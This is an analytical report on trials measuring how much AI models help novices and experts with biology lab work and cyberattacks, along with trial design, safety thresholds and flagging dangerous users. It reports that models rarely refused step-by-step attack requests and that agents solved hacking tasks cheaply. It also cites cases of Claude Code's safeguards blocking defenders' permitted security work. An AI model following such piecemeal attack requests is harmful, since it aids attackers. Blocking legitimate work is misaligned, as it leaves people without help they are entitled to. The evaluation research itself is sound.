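The observed success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting people's chances of success by about three quarters or more than doubling them. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants can substantially change such a comparison.

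The trial is more informative about how many novices finish at all. In the AI group, 4 of 77 finished, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13% for the true success rate. So under these conditions, fewer than a quarter of novices could complete the sequence with mid-2025 models. For someone worried about misuse, this may be more useful than the ratio.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one model that allowed for differences in skill between participants. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) The model gives a probability of about 86% that the effect is positive. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It still makes a very large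 effect on individual tasks unlikely.

### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result in advance: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows the median predictions for the core sequence. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

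| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Nearly everyone overestimated how many novices would succeed, and virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off. Perhaps they have forgotten how hard it is to start without a teacher. The groups were small, though, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

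The forecasts for the AI group were too high, since even the superforecasters' 16% is above the trial's interval of 2% to 13%. The trial does not clearly contradict the forecasts of how much AI helps, because the overall medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25 (27/12), which is within the interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The virologists' medians imply the smallest relative gain, a factor of 1.33, which is almost the same as the combined model's estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence.

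The forecasters seem to have interpreted the result similarly. When 65 of them answered again after seeing it, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Novices at a computer

The second trial came from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people on eight sets of biology problems, from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks that took up to 13 hours. They defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments.

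Ten people with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered the written questions over two months, switching between AI and only the internet, so each person served as their own comparison. A separate group of 47 people with technical degrees did the programming tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI.

Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. They report that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

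Both percentages look low partly because many questions required participants to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, and a single mistake made the whole answer wrong. Random guessing on a list of four would succeed one time in sixteen. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, slightly below that rate. Novices with AI scored 27.7%, while expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%.

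Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. Performance was decoupled from skill, since anyone who saw only the answers would have ranked the philosophy graduate above the virologist. But the comparison probably overstates the novices' advantage, because they had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. In real life, the experts would also have AI.

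The small number of participants is another weakness. If ten people answer many questions, their results can show quite precisely how much AI helped those ten, but much less about how it affects novices in general. Most people who did the written tasks were paid staff, and some participants had experience writing prompts or testing models, so a random sample of novices might have gained less.

Novices did no better with AI on one set of tasks, a long virology design problem, scoring 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Everyone had received the most relevant scientific paper in advance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to find the right source, where AI would have helped most. But they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so it is hard to be sure of the explanation.

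### When the person makes the answer worse

Zhang and colleagues also had the models answer the questions by themselves. On several tests, the models did better without a novice involved.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (laboratory research questions) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from many fields) | 27.8% | 10.7% (average model), 21.1% (best model) |

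On the molecular biology test, the novices scored about half of what they would have scored by copying the model's answer every time. They could choose among several models, so some of the gap may have come from asking a weaker one.

Most participants (83.1%) tried to check what the AI told them, but a person who does not know the subject may reject correct answers about as readily as wrong ones. Those who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. Participants also judged their own answers poorly. When those with AI reported being 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

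This result matters to anyone who judges people by their finished work. In the measurement model from the beginning of this report, people score lower when they give less weight to an AI that is much better than they are. Two equally ignorant people can therefore get very different results because one trusts the AI more. The trial did not test whether the least knowledgeable people could outscore others by relying on AI most, as in the earlier example of a reversal.

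Humanity's Last Exam is the exception, since people with AI beat even the best model working alone. Zhang and colleagues think conversation between person and model helps with open-ended questions. The result could also be explained by a few participants finding the full questions online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on that test early.

### Where the laboratory participants failed

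A September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, compares the two trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The results support this. The computer trial found a 3.4-fold gain in accuracy, while the gain on a typical laboratory task was 1.4-fold. The uncertainty is large, but the two ranges barely overlap.

An obvious explanation is that AI can write an answer but cannot do the physical work of an experiment. In the laboratory, a person had to carry out every step, notice when something had gone wrong and start again, so AI could replace much less of what the person contributed.

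Two details in the laboratory data fit this account. Participants who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells, and the link was about equally strong with AI (an odds ratio of 1.84) and without it (1.95). If AI had been doing most of the work, the link should have been weaker with AI. The same people also tended to succeed at more than one task. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about two people in each group would have managed both. Instead, four people in one group and five in the other completed the whole core sequence, so a few participants were probably better at this or more persistent. These numbers are tiny, though, and reasoning ability is only a rough stand-in for laboratory skill.

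However, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA assembly task and found that many participants failed before manual skill mattered. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable way to join them, all of which they could do at a computer.

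The original study had counted 56 of the 77 AI users as having requested the right materials. Many of them had requested wrong pieces as well, and later used those. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted, going by what people used in their last attempt:

| What happened to the 77 participants with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces or the wrong method | 31 |
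| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 who requested materials had started with such a plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench. But it suggests that poor bench technique was only part of the problem, and that wrong choices at the computer, often based on wrong advice from the models, may have prevented up to 13 successes in the AI group.

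Of the core tasks, AI seemed to help most with growing cells, even though that work depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. This also fits badly with the idea that AI can't help with manual skill. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA, the models often gave them the wrong sequences and supplies.

### Prompts, wrong answers and older models

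The participants may also have used the AI poorly. They had four hours of training in using it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the problem. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes in a piece for METR, which tests AI models, that many people may be slow to learn how to use AI well, so the trial may understate what the models can do.

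However, participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is weak evidence against the prompting explanation, since people who are struggling also ask more questions. Between the second and the eighth week, AI users came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource. Perhaps watching someone handle the equipment taught them more than a written description.

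Wrong answers are harmful mainly when the user cannot recognise them. An experienced biologist might notice that a recommended piece of DNA does not fit, but a novice would carry on for days until the experiment failed, and might then blame their own technique.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that had a cruder version of the problem. A version of ChatGPT often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The researchers switched to another model for the trial itself, which involved ten employees without laboratory experience. Three of the five with AI completed a bacterial experiment at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter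 of the time. Experts also helped people who got stuck, so the result is weak evidence of what novices can do by themselves.

The age of the models cannot explain why the two February trials disagree, because both used models of the same generation, such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. It might explain why the laboratory result was so poor. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle vague or badly written prompts better. Poor prompting and old models therefore overlap as explanations, since a badly worded question that got a wrong answer in 2025 may now get a right one.

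On computer-based tasks, the measured gain from AI was larger with newer models. The review cites an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone in planning a biological threat. Zhang and colleagues found a large gain with models about two years newer. The tests differed, so the comparison is rough, but it would be risky to treat the laboratory result as permanent.

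### How long hands-on skill will remain a limit

Biologists use the term tacit knowledge for know-how that is hard to write down, such as a practised movement or a sense that a culture looks wrong. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner learns to pipette or to work cleanly within days under supervision, or within weeks alone. They estimate that learning to carry out a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose a failure nobody has documented takes years.

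The laboratory trial supports the first part of this. Without AI or a teacher, 78% of the internet group passed the pipetting test and 55.3% learned to grow cells within eight weeks. Jia and colleagues conclude that relying on people's inexperience is a poor security strategy, because the simplest routes to harm require only basic skills. The trial gives less support to that conclusion, since more than nine in ten participants failed to complete even its simplified core sequence. Jia and colleagues might reply that eight weeks is short and that a determined person would keep going. Their estimates of learning times draw on their own decades of laboratory work, not on an experiment. They also work for SecureBio, which was involved in the computer trial and in the reanalysis of the laboratory trial, so these three sources are not fully independent.

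Machines could also replace some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) presents computer-based biology tasks on which leading models match or exceed experts, and also describes a test in a real laboratory. An OpenAI model wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA. A novice would still need access to such a robot, and someone would have to keep it supplied and notice if it failed.

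AI seems to be worse at judging what a result means and what to do about it. In *LabBench* (unrelated to LAB-Bench), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 research projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. A one-sentence hint often brought out the missing knowledge, which suggests that the agents had enough knowledge but failed to identify what mattered. The criteria came from the scientists' own decisions, so an agent would lose points for a different but equally good idea.

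OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, suggests that other tests may miss this weakness because they often use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, while ordinary laboratory work is full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and contradictory observations. A novice faced with these lacks the judgement to interpret them, and perhaps also the knowledge to give the AI the hint it needs.

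### Newer models and PhD biologists

AI companies now report human trials in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes one uplift trial on virology protocols and another on catastrophic scenarios. The participants were biologists with PhD-level training who wrote plans rather than running experiments. Those with AI earned about 64% of the available points, compared with 37% for those with only the internet.

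People who already have expertise can also gain a lot from AI, at least on paper, but the plans still contained serious mistakes. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the card, protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the still earlier Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and in the other trial no plan was judged both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Failures rose from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which is a reason not to read too much into differences between such small groups.

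Mythos Preview alone scored 57.4% on the virology test, where experts score about 22%, but trained biologists who used it could not write a complete protocol. Getting every part of a long plan right is evidently harder than answering separate questions well, even before any lab work begins. This makes it less likely that a lack of manual skill was the only thing holding novices back in 2025.

Stronger models have been released since these trials. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (CB stands for chemical and biological) notes that Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. The company therefore concentrates on whether its models could replace or speed up experts, rather than on how much they help novices. Treating the models as dangerous is a reasonable precaution,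 but it does not establish how much novices would achieve with them in a laboratory. MCNAIR asks Anthropic to run larger trials with people.

The company Reflection tested novices in November 2026 for the release of its model Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which participants wrote plans for a hypothetical biological task with either Beam or the rival model Kimi K3. The plans written with Beam scored lower, which suggests that Beam added little danger beyond what was already available. However, the trial did not measure how much either model helps compared with the internet, and the participants did no laboratory work.

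Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage, and Active Site has said it wants to repeat its trial. The main laboratory evidence on novices still comes from trials of mid-2025 models. After seeing that evidence, the median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. These forecasters had not seen the later analysis of the transcripts. If wrong advice blocked as many participants as Rodriguez and colleagues think, and newer models no longer give it, 7% may be too low.

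## What uplift trials measure when the model does most of the work

How well an uplift trial like the two in biology predicts danger depends on how much of the work the person still does. For someone with unaided skill h, uplift is:

Uplift(h) = chance of success with AI − chance of success without AI

The chances of success with and without AI may both depend on h. If a novice would succeed 5% of the time alone and 10% of the time with AI, the novice's uplift is 5 percentage points. An expert who goes from 60% to 75% has an uplift of 15 points.

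### When the user's skill stops mattering

The table follows these two people as AI takes over more of the task. The numbers are invented.

| What AI does | Novice succeeds | Expert succeeds | Gap | Novice's uplift | Expert's uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 60% | 55 | – | – |
| Answers questions | 10% | 75% | 65 | 5 | 15 |
| Does most steps | 50% | 80% | 30 | 45 | 20 |
| Does everything | 90% | 90% | 0 | 85 | 30 |

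At first AI helps the expert more, because the expert knows what to ask and notices wrong answers. The gap then closes as AI takes over the steps that only the expert could do. In the last row, anyone with AI succeeds 90% of the time, and the novice has far more uplift than the expert only because the novice started lower. In a trial at that point, the AI group's results would reflect the model's ability, while the control group's would reflect what people could do without it.

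Researchers could then replace the AI group with a test of the model alone. With 75 people in the group, the 95% confidence interval around a success rate of 90% is about ±7 points. A thousand runs of the model would narrow that to about ±2 points, and researchers could repeat the test as soon as a new model came out.

This works only if people leave the work to the model. In Zhang and colleagues' computer trial, novices with AI scored about half as well on the molecular biology questions as the models did alone. Testing only the models would have overestimated what those novices could do with AI. It might still have predicted better than the trial what similar people could do a year later, if they trusted the model more or used an agent that did not wait for their decisions.

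### A population in which average uplift misleads

Suppose 10,000 novices and 100 experts might attempt some dangerous task. Without AI, 0.1% of novices and 40% of experts would succeed. With AI, 2% of novices and 50% of experts would.

| | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 | 200 |
| Experts | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 250 |
| Experts' share of the total | 80% | 20% |

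Five times as many people can now complete the task, and most of them are novices. Before AI, an investigator who found that somebody had completed it could be fairly sure that person was an expert, but now that guess would be wrong four times out of five.

The average uplift across all 10,100 people is only 2 points, which hides both changes. Reporting the groups separately is also misleading. Uplift is 1.9 points for novices and 10 points for experts, so the experts look like the greater concern, even though 190 of the 200 additional capable people are novices.

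A trial of ordinary size would also miss the effect. With 75 novices in each group, researchers should expect one or two successes with AI and probably none without it. If nobody in the control group succeeded, a statistically significant difference would require at least six successes in the AI group, which would happen less than 1% of the time. The researchers would almost certainly report no detectable uplift, even though AI had multiplied the number of capable novices by twenty.

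### RAND's cyberattack trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted cyberattacks in a test environment. Some were novices and others were "technical participants", a group that included people with some background in cybersecurity. Half of the participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

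The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three attack chains, each a series of questions leading through a complete attack. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. The estimated uplift in chain completion was generally not statistically significant.

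The trial was too small to give much information about the difference between the 18-point and 5-point gains. If the two tiers were equally large and everybody attempted the easiest chain, each of the four groups had about 39 people. With success rates near 50%, the 95% interval would be about ±22 points around either gain and about ±31 points around the difference between them.

Taken at face value, the gains mean AI narrowed the gap between the tiers by 13 points, but they do not show whether skill stopped predicting success. If technical participants had led by 30 points without AI, they would still lead by 17 with it. On the harder chains, prior skill could predict little within this sample because almost nobody succeeded. Those chains required more skill than either tier had, and the AI of 2025, used as a chatbot, did not supply the missing skill.

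Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally throughout. *Script Kiddie Uplift* found something similar when 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight simple hacking tasks. Those who received AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. Such gains may matter even when they rarely lead to a completed attack, since someone who gets past the first obstacle is more likely to keep trying.

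Safeguards also hindered the RAND participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those refused needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, whereas the laboratory trial in biology was run with the safety classifiers off. A determined attacker might get around refusals more easily than a volunteer. *Script Kiddie Uplift* found that models rarely refused when people asked for an attack one step at a time.

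### The same attacks without participants

Four weeks after RAND published the trial, some of the same researchers reported that its hardest tasks had become easy. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave these tasks to Claude Code running two 2026 models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each task in under an hour, and solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. The human participants in the trial had worked for up to eight hours. The prompts to Claude Code contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only when a program hung.

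Success with AI on these tasks now seems to depend very little on h. A new trial with novices and Claude Code would probably find very large uplift on the harder chains, but the model-only test, which cost $20, had already shown nearly all of it.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. This is likely but untested, because researchers rather than novices ran the tests. A novice might give up when a program hangs, or not notice that it has hung. A small trial could check this. If all twenty novices in a trial succeeded, the 95% interval for the true success rate would run from 83% to 100%. The researchers also saw one model build on progress that another had left behind on a target system, so some attacks may look quicker and cheaper than they would be on a fresh system.

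Between the trial and the retest, the models improved, and an agent that runs commands on its own replaced the chatbot. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) tested the same models in both roles, which helps separate the effects of the two changes. They studied 41 people in a 24-hour university hacking contest with 17 newly written challenges. Participants could use a chatbot built on Claude models from 2025, and the researchers ran autonomous agents with those models on the same challenges.

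Skill still predicted success when participants used the chatbot. Of the participants with little experience of either hacking or AI, 85% solved at most one challenge. Of those with little hacking knowledge but a lot of AI experience, 91% solved several, and those with a lot of both scored highest. But the study measured AI experience by how many security challenges people had already solved with AI, so this measure partly reflects experience with security.

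The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points for under $100, enough for second place among the human teams. With Opus 4.1, which the RAND participants also had, the same agent would have come fifth. So the models of 2025 could do much more as agents than most people got them to do in a chat window. The comparison favors the agents somewhat, because Tang and colleagues tried twelve combinations of agent and model and allowed each up to three attempts per challenge.

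Judging from the chat logs, the people added so little because they typically ran whatever command the chatbot proposed and pasted the result back. Their median delay was 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its commands. Much of the time they were only copying text between the model and the computer, which an agent does by itself. The people who did add something told the chatbot what they had noticed, such as a suspicious delay in a server's replies.

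There is also tentative evidence from a larger contest that AI narrows the gap between strong and weak hackers. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 73% of 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 teams without them. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. But teams chose whether to use agents, and those that managed to connect one may already have been more skilled or committed.

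### Trials in which the models and the people keep changing

RAND's retest shows how quickly a trial can go out of date, and people who run such trials had expected this problem. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025 for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (RCT stands for randomised controlled trial), first published in March. The interviews covered 16 uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity, education and other fields, with a median of 110 participants per study.

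Unlike the pill in a drug trial, an AI model can change during a study, because the company can update it or its safety filters without telling anyone. One practitioner noticed that what seemed to be the same model had begun refusing many more requests. Suppose participants succeed 30% of the time in the first half of a study and 50% in the second, after an update. The researchers would report 40%, which is not the success rate for either version. Companies could prevent this by guaranteeing access to a fixed version throughout the study.

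People's skill at using AI also changes. A novice who has never used a chatbot may gain little from one today and much more after six months of practice. A trial can measure how well people use AI now, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well they will use it over the next few years. Researchers can train participants first, or test their proficiency and report results for each level. If agents increasingly write their own prompts, users' proficiency will matter less, and trials with unpractised users will have underestimated the danger.

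Control groups may also use AI anyway. As one practitioner pointed out, patients in a drug trial can hardly get hold of the drug themselves, but anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. If a share c of the control group secretly uses AI and gains as much from it as the AI group does, then:

Measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift

If the true uplift is 20 points and 30% of the control group cheats by using AI, the trial would measure an uplift of only 14 points. Researchers can monitor devices, block websites or let participants admit to cheating afterwards without penalty. Paying participants for success makes them behave more like real attackers, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

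Even with an honest control group, researchers must decide what to compare AI with. Search engines now include AI answers, and free models keep improving, so an "internet only" group no longer reflects what most people would otherwise use. But if researchers compare each new model only with the one before it, small gains can add up unnoticed. Ten releases that each raise novices' success rate by 4 percentage points would take it from 5% to 45%.

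Paskov and colleagues could recruit only one person from an AI company, and three of the 16 studies will probably never be published, so the sample may miss problems specific to companies' own trials. Still, examples of the practitioners' concerns are easy to find. The RAND participants encountered refusals. The novices in the biology laboratory received wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models often no longer give it.

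More rigour would help with some of these problems and worsen others. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends accepting a new causal claim only at a significance level of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This would reduce false positives, but a trial would need about 70% more participants to have the same chance of detecting an effect. Recruiting them takes time, and the models may change before the trial is over.

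### Novices, experts or agents alone

The usual argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. In the invented population, a small gain among novices increases the number of capable people far more than a larger gain among experts does. Testing novices also shows where they fail, which helps companies decide what their safeguards should block.

Ordinary novice trials cannot reliably detect changes in how often novices succeed when success is rare. Volunteers also work for an hourly wage or for only a few weeks, while someone who wants to cause harm may persist for years. By the time a trial finds that novices succeed, people with more training may have been succeeding for a while.

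That last concern is the main reason to test experts. In the second row of the first table, AI gives the expert 15 points and the novice only 5. An expert may need only one missing piece of knowledge, whereas a novice needs nearly everything. Some past attackers were also trained scientists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with degrees in chemistry and biology, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a researcher at an army biodefence laboratory.

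Experts are expensive and hard to compare, since a new PhD and a professor with twenty years of laboratory work may both count as experts. Researchers can reduce the effect of these differences by giving each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. Even then, an expert trial provides little evidence about how many more people could become dangerous. It may also show little uplift because the experts could already do the task.

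The third option is to test agents alone, which makes most sense where a computer can do all the work. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated networks, including a corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack. Performance kept rising, by up to 59%, as the models received more computing time, which an attacker can buy without having any technical skill.

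Since then, models have solved these simulated networks faster than researchers can replace them. AISI reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one network in 6 of 10 attempts and another, previously unsolved, in 3 of 10. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 2 December that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest network AISI had built.

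These tests leave out much of a real attack. AISI's earlier networks were small, and the agent started with access to them. They had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A skilled operator might still make a difference by choosing a good target, getting in or staying hidden, but a model-only test on such a network cannot show whether they would.

In a more realistic test, Lin, Jones and colleagues ran an agent called ARTEMIS alongside ten security professionals on a university's live network of about 8,000 computers. ARTEMIS outperformed nine of the professionals, while some existing agents did worse than most of them. Tests of "the model alone" therefore measure the model plus its scaffolding, and a weak result may only show that the testers used poor scaffolding.

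A model-only test can also underestimate what people and AI achieve together. Zhang and colleagues found that on Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI beat the best model working alone. Tang and colleagues found that human teams solved more of the reverse-engineering challenges (working out what a program does without its source code) than the agents did, so humans and agents working together might have done better than either alone.

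The choice among the three therefore depends on how much success with AI still varies with skill. Researchers can measure this directly by giving the same tasks to novices with AI, experts with AI and an agent alone. If the novices, experts and agent do about equally well, researchers can test later models with the agent alone and occasionally check that novices still get the same result. If experts do much better, the user's skill still matters, and researchers should find out which steps it affects. This fits RAND's advice to concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a little more help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

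### Safety thresholds that mention the user's training

AI companies use such evidence to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the 2026 policy commits the company, whatever its competitors do, to protections such as classifiers, access controls and security measures once a model reaches the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

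A threshold like this made sense when AI mainly gave advice, because a person's training determined how much they could do with that advice. The threshold's wording becomes hard to apply once the model does most of the work.

How much a model helps depends on what it is compared with. *Principles and Guidelines* points out that many thresholds do not specify whether the people in the comparison already have AI. Suppose novices succeed 1% of the time with a search engine, 20% with last year's free model and 22% with a new one. The new model provides 21 points of uplift over the search engine but only 2 over last year's model. The 2-point figure is relevant to whether withholding the new model would prevent much harm. But a company that looks only at that figure may never notice how dangerous the situation has become, which the 21-point figure shows.

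The reference to basic training can also lead researchers to recruit the wrong people. In the last row of the first table, people without training gain the most, and everyone ends up equally capable. A trial that recruits only science graduates could find modest uplift because the graduates could already do part of the task, and it would miss that people with no training had caught up with them.

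And "significantly" could refer to percentage points or to the number of people. In the invented population, an increase of 1.9 percentage points adds 190 capable novices. A company that acts only when a small trial shows a large average gain might not act even after all 190 have become capable.

A threshold would be clearer if it specified an absolute chance of success for a particular group, and the budget, time and other AI tools the group may use. For the invented task, the threshold could be that 1% of people without relevant training succeed within three months. No ordinary trial could measure 1% precisely, so companies would have to estimate it from success on the separate steps and from tests of the model alone.

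OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity does not depend on the user's training. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to meet it. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI can test this without recruiting participants. That leaves the question of how many users could provide the tools and access, which is easier to answer than how much each would learn from a chatbot.

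A model-only threshold triggers too early if the user is still what limits the results, and safeguards then hinder legitimate researchers for little benefit. For cyberattacks, that risk now seems smaller than the risk of waiting for novice trials, because RAND's results went out of date so quickly.

In biology, someone still has to do the physical work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself in a simulated laboratory. If the model did well, that would be a reason to prepare safeguards. To learn whether a novice could do the same with real cells, researchers would still need a trial with people, at least for the steps the model cannot perform.

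## Identifying dangerous users without a reliable sign of skill

When only trained people could carry out a serious cyberattack, anyone looking for attackers could ignore nearly everyone without training. AI has made this much less safe, because a dangerous user may now have no training.

Suppose an AI company has a million users, 100 of whom are dangerous. An automated check catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If all 100 are among the 10,000 users who are skilled at hacking, the company can limit the check to that group. It catches 0.9 × 100 = 90 dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.01 × 9,900 = 99 harmless ones, so about 48% of the flags (90/189) are correct. If any user could be dangerous, the company has to check all one million. It still catches 90 dangerous users but wrongly flags 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of the flags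 (90/10,089) are correct.

The check is equally accurate in both cases, but reviewing the flags at half an hour each would take about 5,000 hours instead of 95. To get back to 48%, the company would need a check that wrongly flags only 1 harmless user in 10,000.

AI also increases the number of people who could do harm. If 500 users are dangerous instead of 100, about 4% of flags are correct, still far too few to justify banning anyone on a flag alone.

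Skill may still narrow the search somewhat. If half of the 100 dangerous users are skilled, checking only skilled users would catch 45 of those 50, and 31% of the flags would be correct. But the company would never check the other 50. It would also have to identify the skilled users. Among the accounts that Anthropic banned, apparent skill was only weakly related to the other signs of danger.

### What users ask for and what they do

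A request can show what someone wants to make. Anthropic's most capable models automatically block requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk, which have hardly any innocent use. Guru and colleagues also found that the riskiest banned accounts differed from the rest in the techniques they asked about. Extracting stored passwords from a compromised system, for example, was three to five times as common among them, while targeted phishing was about equally common among the most and least risky accounts.

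That comparison included only users Anthropic had already banned, so it doesn't show how often harmless users ask for the same things. When dangerous users are rare, even someone who shows a strong sign of being dangerous is unlikely to be. If 1 in 10,000 users is dangerous, and a request is ten times as common among them as among others, then about 1 in 1,000 users who make that request is dangerous.

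Defenders probably get most of the wrongful flags, because they work with the same material as attackers. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude Code refused to explain part of a worm (malware that spreads by itself), although the worm was targeting Claude Code. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple security holes in their own project. Claude Code found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic's rules allow people to test their own systems, but a request doesn't prove who owns the project.

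A flag may concern text the user didn't write, because Anthropic's classifiers also check the files, search results and other text that the model reads (van de Meer, 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*).

These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often harmless work gets blocked. However, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the default safeguards as conservative and says they "block most cyber work".

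Acting in a live system is a more serious warning sign than preparing to do so. Among the banned accounts, moving through a victim's network was the strongest marker of high risk. Live activity seems to have become slightly more common. Between the first and second halves of the study year, automated data theft rose by 6.2%, and tool development fell by 12%.

Penetration testers can use the same commands as attackers, but with the owner's permission, and the contract that makes their work legal usually isn't part of the conversation. System administrators also log in to remote machines all day. Live activity also comes late, so a company that waited for it would often notice an attacker only after the break-in.

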